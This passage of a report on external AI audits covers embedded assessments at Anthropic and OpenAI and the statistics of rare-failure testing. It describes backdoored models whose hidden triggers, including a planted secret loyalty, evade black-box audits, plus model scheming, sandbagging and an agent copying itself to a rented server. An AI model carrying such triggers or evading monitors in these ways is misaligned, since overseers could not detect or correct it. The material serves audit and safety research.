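Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not search for examples that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could also veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto makes a favourable review less convincing, since an unfavourable one might never be published. This is less of a concern here because the published review calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

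METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data in addition to the private report, and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

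### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internal activity. The table takes Transluce's terms from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the other three groups' terms from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

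| Group | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
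| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks, public report on released models only |

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and approves the staff. Transluce may ask for more access as it goes, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including any on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

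These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

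Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

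### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

The agreement with Apollo was in dispute within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the negotiations.

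The scope matters because of what Apollo set out to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not reveal a tendency towards it.
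- No model attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence from one part of one model's training could support the first claim for that part, but it would reveal nothing about attempts during internal use. Apollo would be much like an auditor who spends all 300 queries on adult doses and learns nothing about infants. Nightingale likewise called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

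Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to start with a narrow scope and widen it later, and its announcement did divide Apollo's work into two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems. That is hard to reconcile with Meinke's description, so either OpenAI narrowed its offer or Meinke described it too narrowly. The talks were still going on when Faisal's article appeared on December 5.

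Before the dispute, Apollo had said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Why companies limit access

Charnock and colleagues set out the companies' reasons for limiting deeper access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Auditors who retrain a model or study its filters learn how to get around its safeguards, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

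Access also takes up staff time. Employees have to set up the safeguards, supervise the auditors and answer their questions, often just before a release, when those employees are busiest.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle such problems. Companies can give auditors temporary accounts with only the permissions they need, log everything they do, and show them sensitive documents in supervised rooms. An auditor can study a model's internals through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A single liaison and standard terms would reduce the burden on staff. GovAI adds that working on the company's premises allows stronger security controls than remote access.

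These replies are most convincing for documents and supervised on-site work, where companies can copy existing practice. Some technical solutions are less mature, such as secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let people run agreed tests without seeing the underlying data. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

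Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer who sees them in advance can fix only the model's answers to those questions. This may be harder for evaluators who work on devices the developer supplies than for outsiders with ordinary accounts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests.

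### The case for staying outside

Most auditors will never get this kind of access. OpenAI chose four groups, and academic and consumer organisations cannot require it to add another. Embedding also takes up scarce staff. If Apollo still has the 15 to 20 staff that Brundage and colleagues counted, a team of six at one company takes up 30% to 40% of them for four months. Under the Illinois law, only auditors retained by the largest developers will get access to documents. Auditors without this access still have to make the most of a small query budget.

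Auditors may also find it easier to stay independent if they work from outside the company. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any powers it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

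METR criticised or questioned Anthropic's assessment in both of its reviews, which is some evidence against the charge. But both times it accepted the main conclusion that the risk was low, and two reviews are too few to show how METR would act if it thought a release should be stopped. Unlike the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, METR has no legal powers and can only publish its disagreement or leave.

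It can also be hard to tell an assessor from a contractor. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

An outsider with an ordinary account doesn't need the company to approve its staff or findings, although the terms of use may restrict some tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. An outsider can decide case by case whether a delay would protect users or only the company. Other people can also repeat an outsider's test while the company still sells the same version, whereas readers of an embedded assessment often must trust evidence they cannot see.

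Deeper access does not guarantee a correct answer. The auditors in the UK institute's sandbagging exercise could study the models' internal activity and still misjudged four of the five models. On AuditBench, the most helpful tool needs only black-box access.

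## Whether any design can rule out rare failures with few queries

With a random sample, an auditor needs about 3/*p* queries without a failure to rule out a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence. In the worst case, no design does much better. Designs that need far fewer queries rely on assumptions about the model, which the auditor must be willing to defend.

### One trigger among a thousand inputs

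Suppose a model accepts 1,000 different inputs, fails on one of them and answers the other 999 normally. The failing input, called the trigger, is equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

Until an adaptive auditor finds the trigger, every answer is a pass, so a fixed rule for choosing queries produces a list that could have been written before the audit began. A list of *n* different inputs contains the trigger with probability *n*/1,000, so 300 queries find it 30% of the time. Making some choices at random doesn't improve these odds, because it only selects one of many such lists, none of which has a better chance.

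With *M* possible inputs, the probability of finding the trigger in *n* queries is at most *n*/*M*. For 1,000 inputs and 300 queries, that maximum is 30%, and a random sample that allows repeats finds the trigger 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the random sample needs 2,995 queries, while an auditor who never repeats a query needs 950. No rule can reduce the number of queries by more than this factor of about three. If the model accepts billions of inputs and fails on a random 0.1% of them, a random sample hardly ever repeats a query, so avoiding repeats saves almost no queries.

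Godinot and colleagues use the same reasoning in their theorem about models that can produce any pattern of answers. They also prove a version for models that can do so only approximately, with a bounded share of errors.

The argument works only if the auditor has no reason to suspect one input more than another, and if the tests a model passes give no hint of where the trigger is. Neither condition holds for the medicines assistant's answers about infant doses.

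### What the hidden-trigger proofs add

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument to models with too many possible inputs to list. A hash function gives every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves when that number is below ε. However the auditor chooses the queries, each new one has probability ε of causing misbehavior. The chance of seeing any misbehavior in *m* queries is therefore at most *m*ε. Misbehavior on different inputs is also independent in this construction, so the exact chance is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, the same as for a random sample.

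Srivastava also asks how wrong an estimate of the deployed failure rate must be if triggers are rare in the test set but common among users. Let ε be their share of test inputs, δ their share of users' inputs, and *L* the difference in average harm between triggered and normal answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an auditor who draws *m* random test inputs, there is always a model for which the average error is at least

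(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

With ε = 0.1%, δ = 10%, *L* = 1 and 300 queries, that is 1.9 percentage points, whatever formula the auditor uses.

The corresponding bound for adaptive auditors is (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), or about 0.02 percentage points after 100 queries with the same ε and *L*. It is much smaller because the hash function spreads the triggers evenly, so they are as rare among users' inputs as among the auditor's. This proof therefore doesn't show that an adaptive auditor would miss a failure that users often encounter.

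Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a model in which whoever supplies the deployed inputs holds a secret key and can make every one of them a trigger, while an auditor without the key has almost no chance of finding a trigger in any feasible number of queries. The result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it fails if the auditor has some way to compute the function. Srivastava stresses that all these models are worst cases that show no sign of the failure on any input that isn't a trigger, and that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this.

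Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study agents trained by reinforcement learning. The auditor wants to know which of *M* behaviours an agent has, when all of them earn nearly the same reward. If any one query can reveal at most *b* of these behaviours, an auditor with *n* queries identifies the right one with probability at most

(*nb* + 1)/*M*

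The extra 1 is for a final guess. With 1,024 possible behaviours and *b* = 1, the auditor needs 921 queries to succeed 90% of the time.

This bound favors the auditor because it assumes that each query reveals the exact probability of every action the agent might take. An auditor who sees only one sampled action at a time may need far more queries. The number needed is then on the order of *M*/β, where β measures how much the auditor learns from one sample taken at the trigger. Suppose the trigger could be in any of 256 places and raises the probability of some action from 50% to 54%. By the scale that Shihab and colleagues use, finding it takes on the order of 160,000 samples. The simple *n*/*M* argument assumed that one query on the trigger always exposes the failure, which is often false for models that pick their words at random.

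An audit can be easy even when many behaviours are possible. Shihab and colleagues describe an agent that crosses an 8 × 8 grid by one of 3,432 equally short routes. An auditor can identify the route with 14 queries by asking for the agent's move at each square it reaches. The first answer rules out half of the routes, whereas a pass in the hidden-trigger case rules out only one input.

### A planted behaviour that audits missed

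Someone can deliberately train a model to come close to the worst case. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular person under narrow conditions and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions.

They then audited the models with five techniques, collecting 30 answers from each model with each technique. When the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, none of the 150 answers from any model revealed the behaviour, even if the auditors knew the conditions that triggered it. When they did know, between 0% and 17% of answers revealed it, depending on the model and technique. An automated auditor that held whole conversations also could not tell the altered models from normal ones without knowing whom they favoured.

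If those 150 answers had come from a random sample of users' requests, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would have been 2%. That bound could easily have been correct, because so few ordinary requests meet the conditions. The experiment shows that passes from a real language model can be almost as uninformative as the proofs assume. It used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with a deliberately hidden behaviour, so it does not show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

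### Whether access to the inside removes the limit

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. A language model that rated samples of the data could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, though less precisely than when they were common.

Srivastava argues that a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, also escapes the limit. Suppose a probe flags 90% of triggered inputs and 10% of normal ones. If it flags 18% of users' inputs, the estimated share of triggers is

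(18% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 10%

However, the probe in this calculation runs on real users' inputs, and much of the benefit comes from having those inputs. If 10% of them cause a visible failure, an auditor without a probe could send 29 to the model and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The probe helps most when the judge cannot recognise a failure from the answer. It is much less useful for rare triggers. If triggers made up 0.1% of inputs, this probe would flag 10.08% of inputs, compared with 10% if there were no triggers, and the auditor would need over half a million inputs before that difference reached two standard errors. The auditor also needs positive controls to learn the probe's error rates.

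How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on what the audit is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and network size. More queries and larger networks helped more than deeper access in estimating fairness gaps in simple classifiers. Access to internal activity helped most in detecting a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. In lie detection tests on four large language models, one layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the auditor's training.

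### Auditing a dangerous task one step at a time

The strongest counterexample to needing about 3/*p* queries comes from tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how an auditor can certify a very low risk from a few dozen short trials.

Suppose a regulator worries that an agent could set up a copy of itself. The agent would have to rent a server, pay for it, install its software there and start it, in that order. Completing the task counts as a failure in this audit, so missing a step is the safe outcome. The auditor sets up the situation at the start of each step, puts the agent in it and records whether the agent completes that step.

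In the simplest case, every missed step sends the agent back to the beginning. Call the number of steps *k* and the number of attempts in deployment *B*, where each try at a single step counts as one attempt. To finish the task, the agent must complete all *k* steps in an unbroken run. The run can end at attempt *k* at the earliest and at attempt *B* at the latest, so there are *B* − *k* + 1 places for it. The chance of completing every step in any one of these places is at most *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>, where each *p* is the chance of completing that step. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

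risk ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>

A four-step sequence can start at 97 places in 100 attempts. To keep the risk at or below 1%, the product of the four steps' chances must be no more than 0.01/97, or one in 9,700.

An agent exactly at that limit, with equal chances at all four steps, completes each step about 10.1% of the time. If the auditor runs eight short trials at each step, this agent will fail all 32 trials with probability 0.899<sup>32</sup>, or 3.3%. With seven trials per step, the probability would be 5.1%, just too high for 95% confidence. The auditor can therefore certify an agent that fails all 32 short trials.

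An agent with uneven abilities is easier to detect. If it completed the first step only 1% of the time, it would need a 22% chance of completing each of the other three for the four probabilities to have the same product, and it would fail all 32 trials only 0.3% of the time.

Without splitting the task, the auditor would have to show that a complete trial, which starts at the first step and ends at the first miss, succeeds less than once in 9,700 times. That takes about 29,000 trials without a success. Running 299 campaigns of up to 100 attempts each would take a similar number, up to 29,900 attempts.

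The saving is so large because four chances of about one in ten multiply to one in ten thousand, and an auditor can measure a chance of one in ten with a few dozen trials. For a confidence level of 1 − α and a risk limit of *r*, the number of short trials is roughly

ln(1/α) × [(*B* − *k* + 1)/*r*]<sup>1/*k*</sup>

For a one-step task, the exponent is 1 and there is no saving. The auditor must fix the number of trials at each step in advance, and cannot use this certificate if the agent completes even one trial.

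### Why each step gets the same number of trials

Suppose the auditor used 20 of the 32 trials on renting the server and only four on each of the other steps. An agent that rents a server 3% of the time and completes each of the other steps 15% of the time would be just at the risk limit, and it would pass this audit 7.7% of the time. An uneven plan makes it easier for an agent to pass if it is best at the steps the auditor tests least.

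Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that as the risk limit becomes very small, every plan that uses close to the minimum number of trials must divide them equally among the steps that matter. At ordinary budgets, the best division can be slightly uneven, such as 48.65% to 51.35% in their example with two steps and three attempts.

### When the agent keeps its progress

In many real tasks, an agent does not have to start over after a failure. An agent that has rented a server usually still has it after an installation error. If the agent keeps all its progress, it needs to complete each of the four steps only once, at any four of its 100 attempts. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose those four attempts, and this number replaces 97 in the bound. The limit on each step falls from 10.1% to 0.71%, and the auditor needs 106 short trials per step, or 424 in all.

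The gap grows with more attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many short trials are needed to certify a risk of one in 10,000 over a million attempts, at 97.5% confidence. An auditor needs about 1,200 if every failed attempt erases all the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps all of it.

Some tasks have checkpoints, so a failed step erases only the progress since the last one. An agent with enough attempts is almost certain to get through a short stretch between checkpoints eventually. The auditor then gains almost nothing from testing steps in the short stretches and should divide almost all the trials equally among the steps in the longer ones.

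The same results can therefore support very different claims. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published tests in which two Gemini models each failed all ten trials at every step of a four-step task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts such a record would cover under their assumptions, for a 1% risk at 97.5% confidence. It covers ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, but if failures erase all progress, it covers up to 169 by the simple bound and 185 by a more exact computer search.

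### The assumption that the audit cannot test

The certificate holds only if the agent's chance of completing a step in deployment never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared situation. This must be true after every possible history, regardless of what the agent has learned or how users have helped it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it.

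Limiting the average chance of completing each step is not enough to keep a campaign's risk below the regulator's limit. Suppose something that stays the same throughout a campaign, such as the user's choice of wording, makes the agent complete every step in 5% of campaigns and none in the other 95%. In short trials that each start afresh, the agent would complete each step 5% of the time. Multiplying those chances gives a risk of at most 0.06% over 100 attempts, but the true risk is 5%, five times the regulator's limit. This agent would pass the 32-trial audit 19% of the time.

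The assumption thus excludes agents with a hidden trigger that unlocks every step at once, which is why the method can avoid the worst-case bounds. If the steps can depend on one another in any way, 32 short trials are about as informative as 32 complete ones, and the upper bound on the chance of a single complete success is about 9% instead of one in 9,700.

The assumption can also fail in more ordinary ways. The agent may improve with practice, or arrive at a step with useful information that the auditor's prepared situation lacks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research finding that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The method also assumes that the agent cannot skip a step or find another route. An auditor could make the prepared situations more realistic by copying them from the agent's own complete runs, but an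 agent that rarely finishes the first three steps will supply few examples for the fourth.

### What pays for each saving

Outsiders can check assumptions that concern only what the auditor does. Assumptions about the model are harder to check, because an auditor who sees only passes cannot tell whether importance sampling is missing a kind of failure or whether a trigger links the steps of a task. Most of the large savings in the table depend on assumptions about the model.

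| Approach | Saving | Assumption that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random sample | None: 2,995 queries to rule out a 0.1% failure rate | The draws are random and independent, and the auditor fixes their number in advance |
| Active testing | A median of 32% less squared error for Berrada and colleagues; 5 to 41 times fewer queries at the stricter fairness target for Hartmann and colleagues | The surrogate predicts the model's losses well or can imitate its scores |
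| Search for failures | About 20 queries to find wrong infant doses, instead of hundreds | Failures cluster where the auditor looks; a failed search counts only if the method succeeds on positive controls |
| Sequential testing | About five queries to show that infant doses far exceed a 0.1% limit; no saving in certifying that limit | The auditor places each bet before seeing the answer, and the judge raises no false alarms |
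| Forecast from the riskiest prompts | A test of 1,000 prompts or fewer to predict the worst of up to 90,000 | The highest risks follow a straight line, and users' prompts resemble the test prompts |
| Importance sampling | 10 to 20 times fewer samples for Angell and colleagues | The altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough |
| Step-by-step certification | 32 short trials instead of about 29,000 complete ones | The steps have a fixed order, every miss erases all progress, and deployed success rates never exceed measured ones |
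| Separate tests of model and filter | About 600 queries instead of 29,956 | The developer grants access, and the filter misses the model's own dangerous answers no more often than the auditor's examples |

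## Whether to spread the budget evenly or concentrate it

In the worst case, an auditor needs about 3,000 queries to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% for one kind of request. Most auditors worry about several kinds and don't have enough queries to test each one that thoroughly, so they have to choose where to accept weaker evidence. They also have to decide whether to ask new questions or repeat old ones, and how much of the budget to use for checking the answers.

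### Neyman allocation

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample among categories so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a version that allows for unequal costs. The number of queries in each category should be proportional to

share of use × standard deviation / √(cost of one query)

For yes/no results, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the category's failure rate. It is 0.3 at a failure rate of 10% and about 0.03 at 0.1%.

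Suppose a tenth of the questions to a medical assistant concern children, and the model gets 10% of those wrong, compared with 0.1% of the rest. With 3,000 queries, Neyman allocation assigns 1,540 to questions about children and 1,460 to the others. Weighting each category's failure rate by its share of use then gives an overall rate with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for a random sample of the same size. If questions about children cost four times as much to test, their share of the queries falls from about half to about a third.

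The auditor does not know the standard deviations in advance because they depend on verdicts that nobody has before the audit (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). *Position* (2025), which treats each test question as its own category, recommends running a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations, then using the formula to allocate the remaining queries.

### When no failures have appeared yet

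The pilot can badly distort the allocation when failures are rare. If the auditor of the medical assistant starts with 100 questions about adults, there is a 90% chance that all the answers will be safe. If they all are, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no further queries to questions about adults, which make up nine tenths of what users ask. If no category has produced a failure, every estimate is zero and the formula cannot produce an allocation.

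Morikawa, Pervin and Kim compared several allocation rules with an ideal Neyman allocation, based on the true standard deviations, in a simulation with five categories whose failure rates ranged from 2% to 35%. The squared error was up to 79 times the ideal allocation's for a rule that always followed its latest estimates, up to 38 times for a pilot followed by a fixed allocation, and at most 1.5 times for an equal split.

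Morikawa and colleagues' method applies Thompson sampling to the standard deviations and sends each query wherever the drawn values imply the largest gain in precision. Its squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. However, its advantage over an equal split was small on real data. When they estimated how often a classifier mislabelled online comments, the equal split's squared error was 1% to 21% above the ideal.

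Simpler safeguards also work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum for each category's estimated variance and number of samples. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. Since the standard deviation of a yes/no result cannot exceed 0.5, their most variable category gets at most 1.67 times as many queries, relative to its size, as their least variable one. Much of their improvement over random sampling must therefore come from sorting the questions into categories, and less from the unequal allocation.

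An auditor who knows nothing about the categories except how much each is used should divide the queries among them in proportion to use. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, no other fixed division gives a stronger guarantee on the overall rate.

### Twelve categories and 3,000 queries

An auditor may want an answer on each category of risk rather than a precise overall rate, for example when a regulator asks about twelve categories.

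An even split of 3,000 queries across twelve categories gives each one 250. If a category produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.2%. But each of the twelve bounds has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident that all twelve hold, the auditor can divide the 5% equally among them, which raises each zero-failure bound to 2.2%.

Suppose the auditor instead gives 1,800 queries to the most worrying category and 109 to each of the others.

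| Upper bound after no failures | Even split | 1,800 queries in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured category | 1.2% | 0.17% |
| Each other category | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Favoured category, all twelve bounds together | 2.2% | 0.30% |
| Each other category, all twelve bounds together | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Overall rate, if all categories are equally common | 0.10% | 0.23% |

Concentrating the queries on one category makes the bound on its failure rate seven times tighter and the bounds for the other eleven a little over twice as loose. It also more than doubles the bound on the overall failure rate, because any of the eleven thinly tested categories could contain undetected failures.

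Neither plan has nearly enough queries to certify every category at 0.1%. That would take 2,995 queries per category, or about 36,000 in total, and more if all the bounds had to hold simultaneously.

### Weighting by severity

An auditor might favour one category because its failures would do more harm. Suppose a failure there is 100 times as harmful as one in any of the other eleven, and failures are equally common in all twelve.

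One approach is to minimize the sum of the categories' upper bounds, each multiplied by the category's severity. Because each bound is roughly 3/*n*, the sum is smallest when queries are allocated in proportion to the square root of severity. The severe category then gets 1,429 queries, for a bound of 0.21%, and each of the others gets 143, for a bound of 2.1%.

A more cautious auditor might want the worst possible harm to be the same in every category. That auditor would allocate queries in proportion to severity, with 2,703 for the severe category and 27 for each of the others. The upper bounds on the failure rate would then be 0.11% for the severe category and 10.5% for each of the others. Few regulators would accept a report that could not rule out a 10% failure rate in eleven categories, even for mild harms.

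Severity affects the number of queries much less under Kaur's method, because each safe answer multiplies the evidence. If the failure rate that would cause concern is 1%, each tenfold increase in the harm of an unsafe release adds only about 457 queries. Severe harms take many queries to test mainly because people worry about them at lower failure rates, and at 0.1% the same increase adds about 4,600.

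All of these weights are value judgements, so the auditor should publish them with the number of queries in each category. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a rule that optimises one average can neglect groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend minimum quotas. Thompson sampling needs these quotas too, since it put most of its tests into two of twelve categories in an earlier example.

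### New prompts or repeats of the same prompt

Within a category, an auditor with 300 queries can ask 300 questions once each or 30 questions ten times each. Repeating questions usually provides less information, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if every question has the same chance of producing a failure, and 1 if the model always fails on some questions and never on others. With *m* answers per question, the variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than it would be with separate questions by a factor called the design effect:

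1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the medicines audit, the model gets a fifth of infant doses wrong. It may answer each infant question wrongly 20% of the time, in which case ρ is about 0.2. Asking 30 questions ten times each then has a design effect of 2.8, so the 300 answers give as much information as about 108 independent ones. If the model instead always fails on a fifth of infant questions and never on the others, ρ is 1 and the 300 answers give only as much information as 30.

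Repeating questions also makes the auditor more likely to miss the problem altogether. The chance of seeing no failures is 55% with 300 separate questions. With 30 questions asked ten times each, it is 76% if the failures are random and 94% if they are consistent.

The same correction applies to prompts that are variations on a template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the full set would be about as informative as 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns auditors not to put this effective sample size into the ordinary zero-failure formula, because the design effect describes the variance of an average. A model of the clustering, such as a beta-binomial distribution, gives a better bound.

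In practice, ρ can be high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two styles of prompt. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all the runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), and ρ would probably be lower at a higher temperature.

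### When repeats are worth paying for

Repeats make sense when good questions are expensive. If writing and checking a prompt costs *c*<sub>p</sub> and getting and marking one answer costs *c*<sub>s</sub>, the best number of answers per prompt is

√[(*c*<sub>p</sub>/*c*<sub>s</sub>) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a pharmacist charges $9 to write a realistic dose question, and each answer costs 25 cents to get and mark. With ρ = 0.2, the best number of answers per question is √(36 × 4) = 12. A budget of $1,000 then covers 83 questions with twelve answers each, and the standard error is about 40% smaller than if the same budget were spent on 108 questions asked once each. With ρ = 0.74, close to the median that Zhou and colleagues found, the best number is between three and four, and the standard error is about 7% smaller than with questions asked once.

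Writing a new prompt doesn't count against an outside auditor's rate limit. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives that one answer per prompt is best when new prompts use no extra budget. Auditors still need a few repeats to estimate ρ, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

An auditor may eventually run out of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Once the auditor had asked every available question, more calls under the plan of taking one answer per question did not reduce the error, while dividing the calls among questions and rewordings of them roughly halved it. Rewordings are especially useful in a safety audit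 because a small change in wording can turn a very rare failure into a common one.

To compare two models, the auditor should give both the same prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt from each model. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out when the auditor subtracts one model's failure rate from the other's. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the noise from randomness in how a model words its answers.

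### Fifty-four flagged answers

The auditor also has to judge every answer, and judging reliably can cost more than the queries. Suppose an auditor sends 5,000 queries to a model with a failure rate of 0.1%, and an automated judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The model produces about five failures, and the judge catches four or five of them. The judge also flags about 50 of the 4,995 safe answers, so only about one in twelve of the roughly 54 flagged answers is a real failure.

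If a pharmacist takes five minutes per answer and charges $100 an hour, checking the 54 takes four and a half hours and costs $450. At the Claude Opus 4.1 prices given earlier, the 5,000 short queries would cost $225. Checking all 5,000 answers by hand would take over 400 hours and cost about $42,000.

A second automated judge can reduce the pharmacist's work. *Agentic Security* gives the example of one that catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of safe answers. If it checks only the answers the first judge flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about nine flagged answers remain, of which nearly four are real failures. But the two judges together catch only 76.5% of failures. If both judges are prompts to the same underlying model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second verdict would add little.

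The auditor could try to avoid manual review by correcting the flag rate mathematically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that in this case becomes

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With a flag rate of 1.089%, this gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct failure rate. But if the auditor had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Even with 1,000 hand-checked safe answers, the standard error of the false-alarm rate would be 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate. The correction works much better for common failures.

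Checking a random subset of the answers has a similar weakness. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human reviews an auditor can save by combining them with a judge's verdicts, as in prediction-powered inference. If the judge's verdicts explain a share *R*² of the variation in the human ones, the auditor needs at least 1 − *R*² of the reviews required without the judge. With *R*² = 0.7 and 2,000 automated verdicts, 65 human reviews are as good as 200 without the judge. For the judge in the 5,000-query audit, *R*² is only 0.07 because most of its flags are false alarms, so the auditor would still need at least 93% of the reviews. Kim also finds that auditors should send more reviews to the categories where the judge predicts human verdicts poorly, although this saved at most 13% in the cases studied.

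When failures are this rare, it is better for the auditor to have a person check every flagged answer. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that the judge missed.

### How judge errors weaken a zero-failure result

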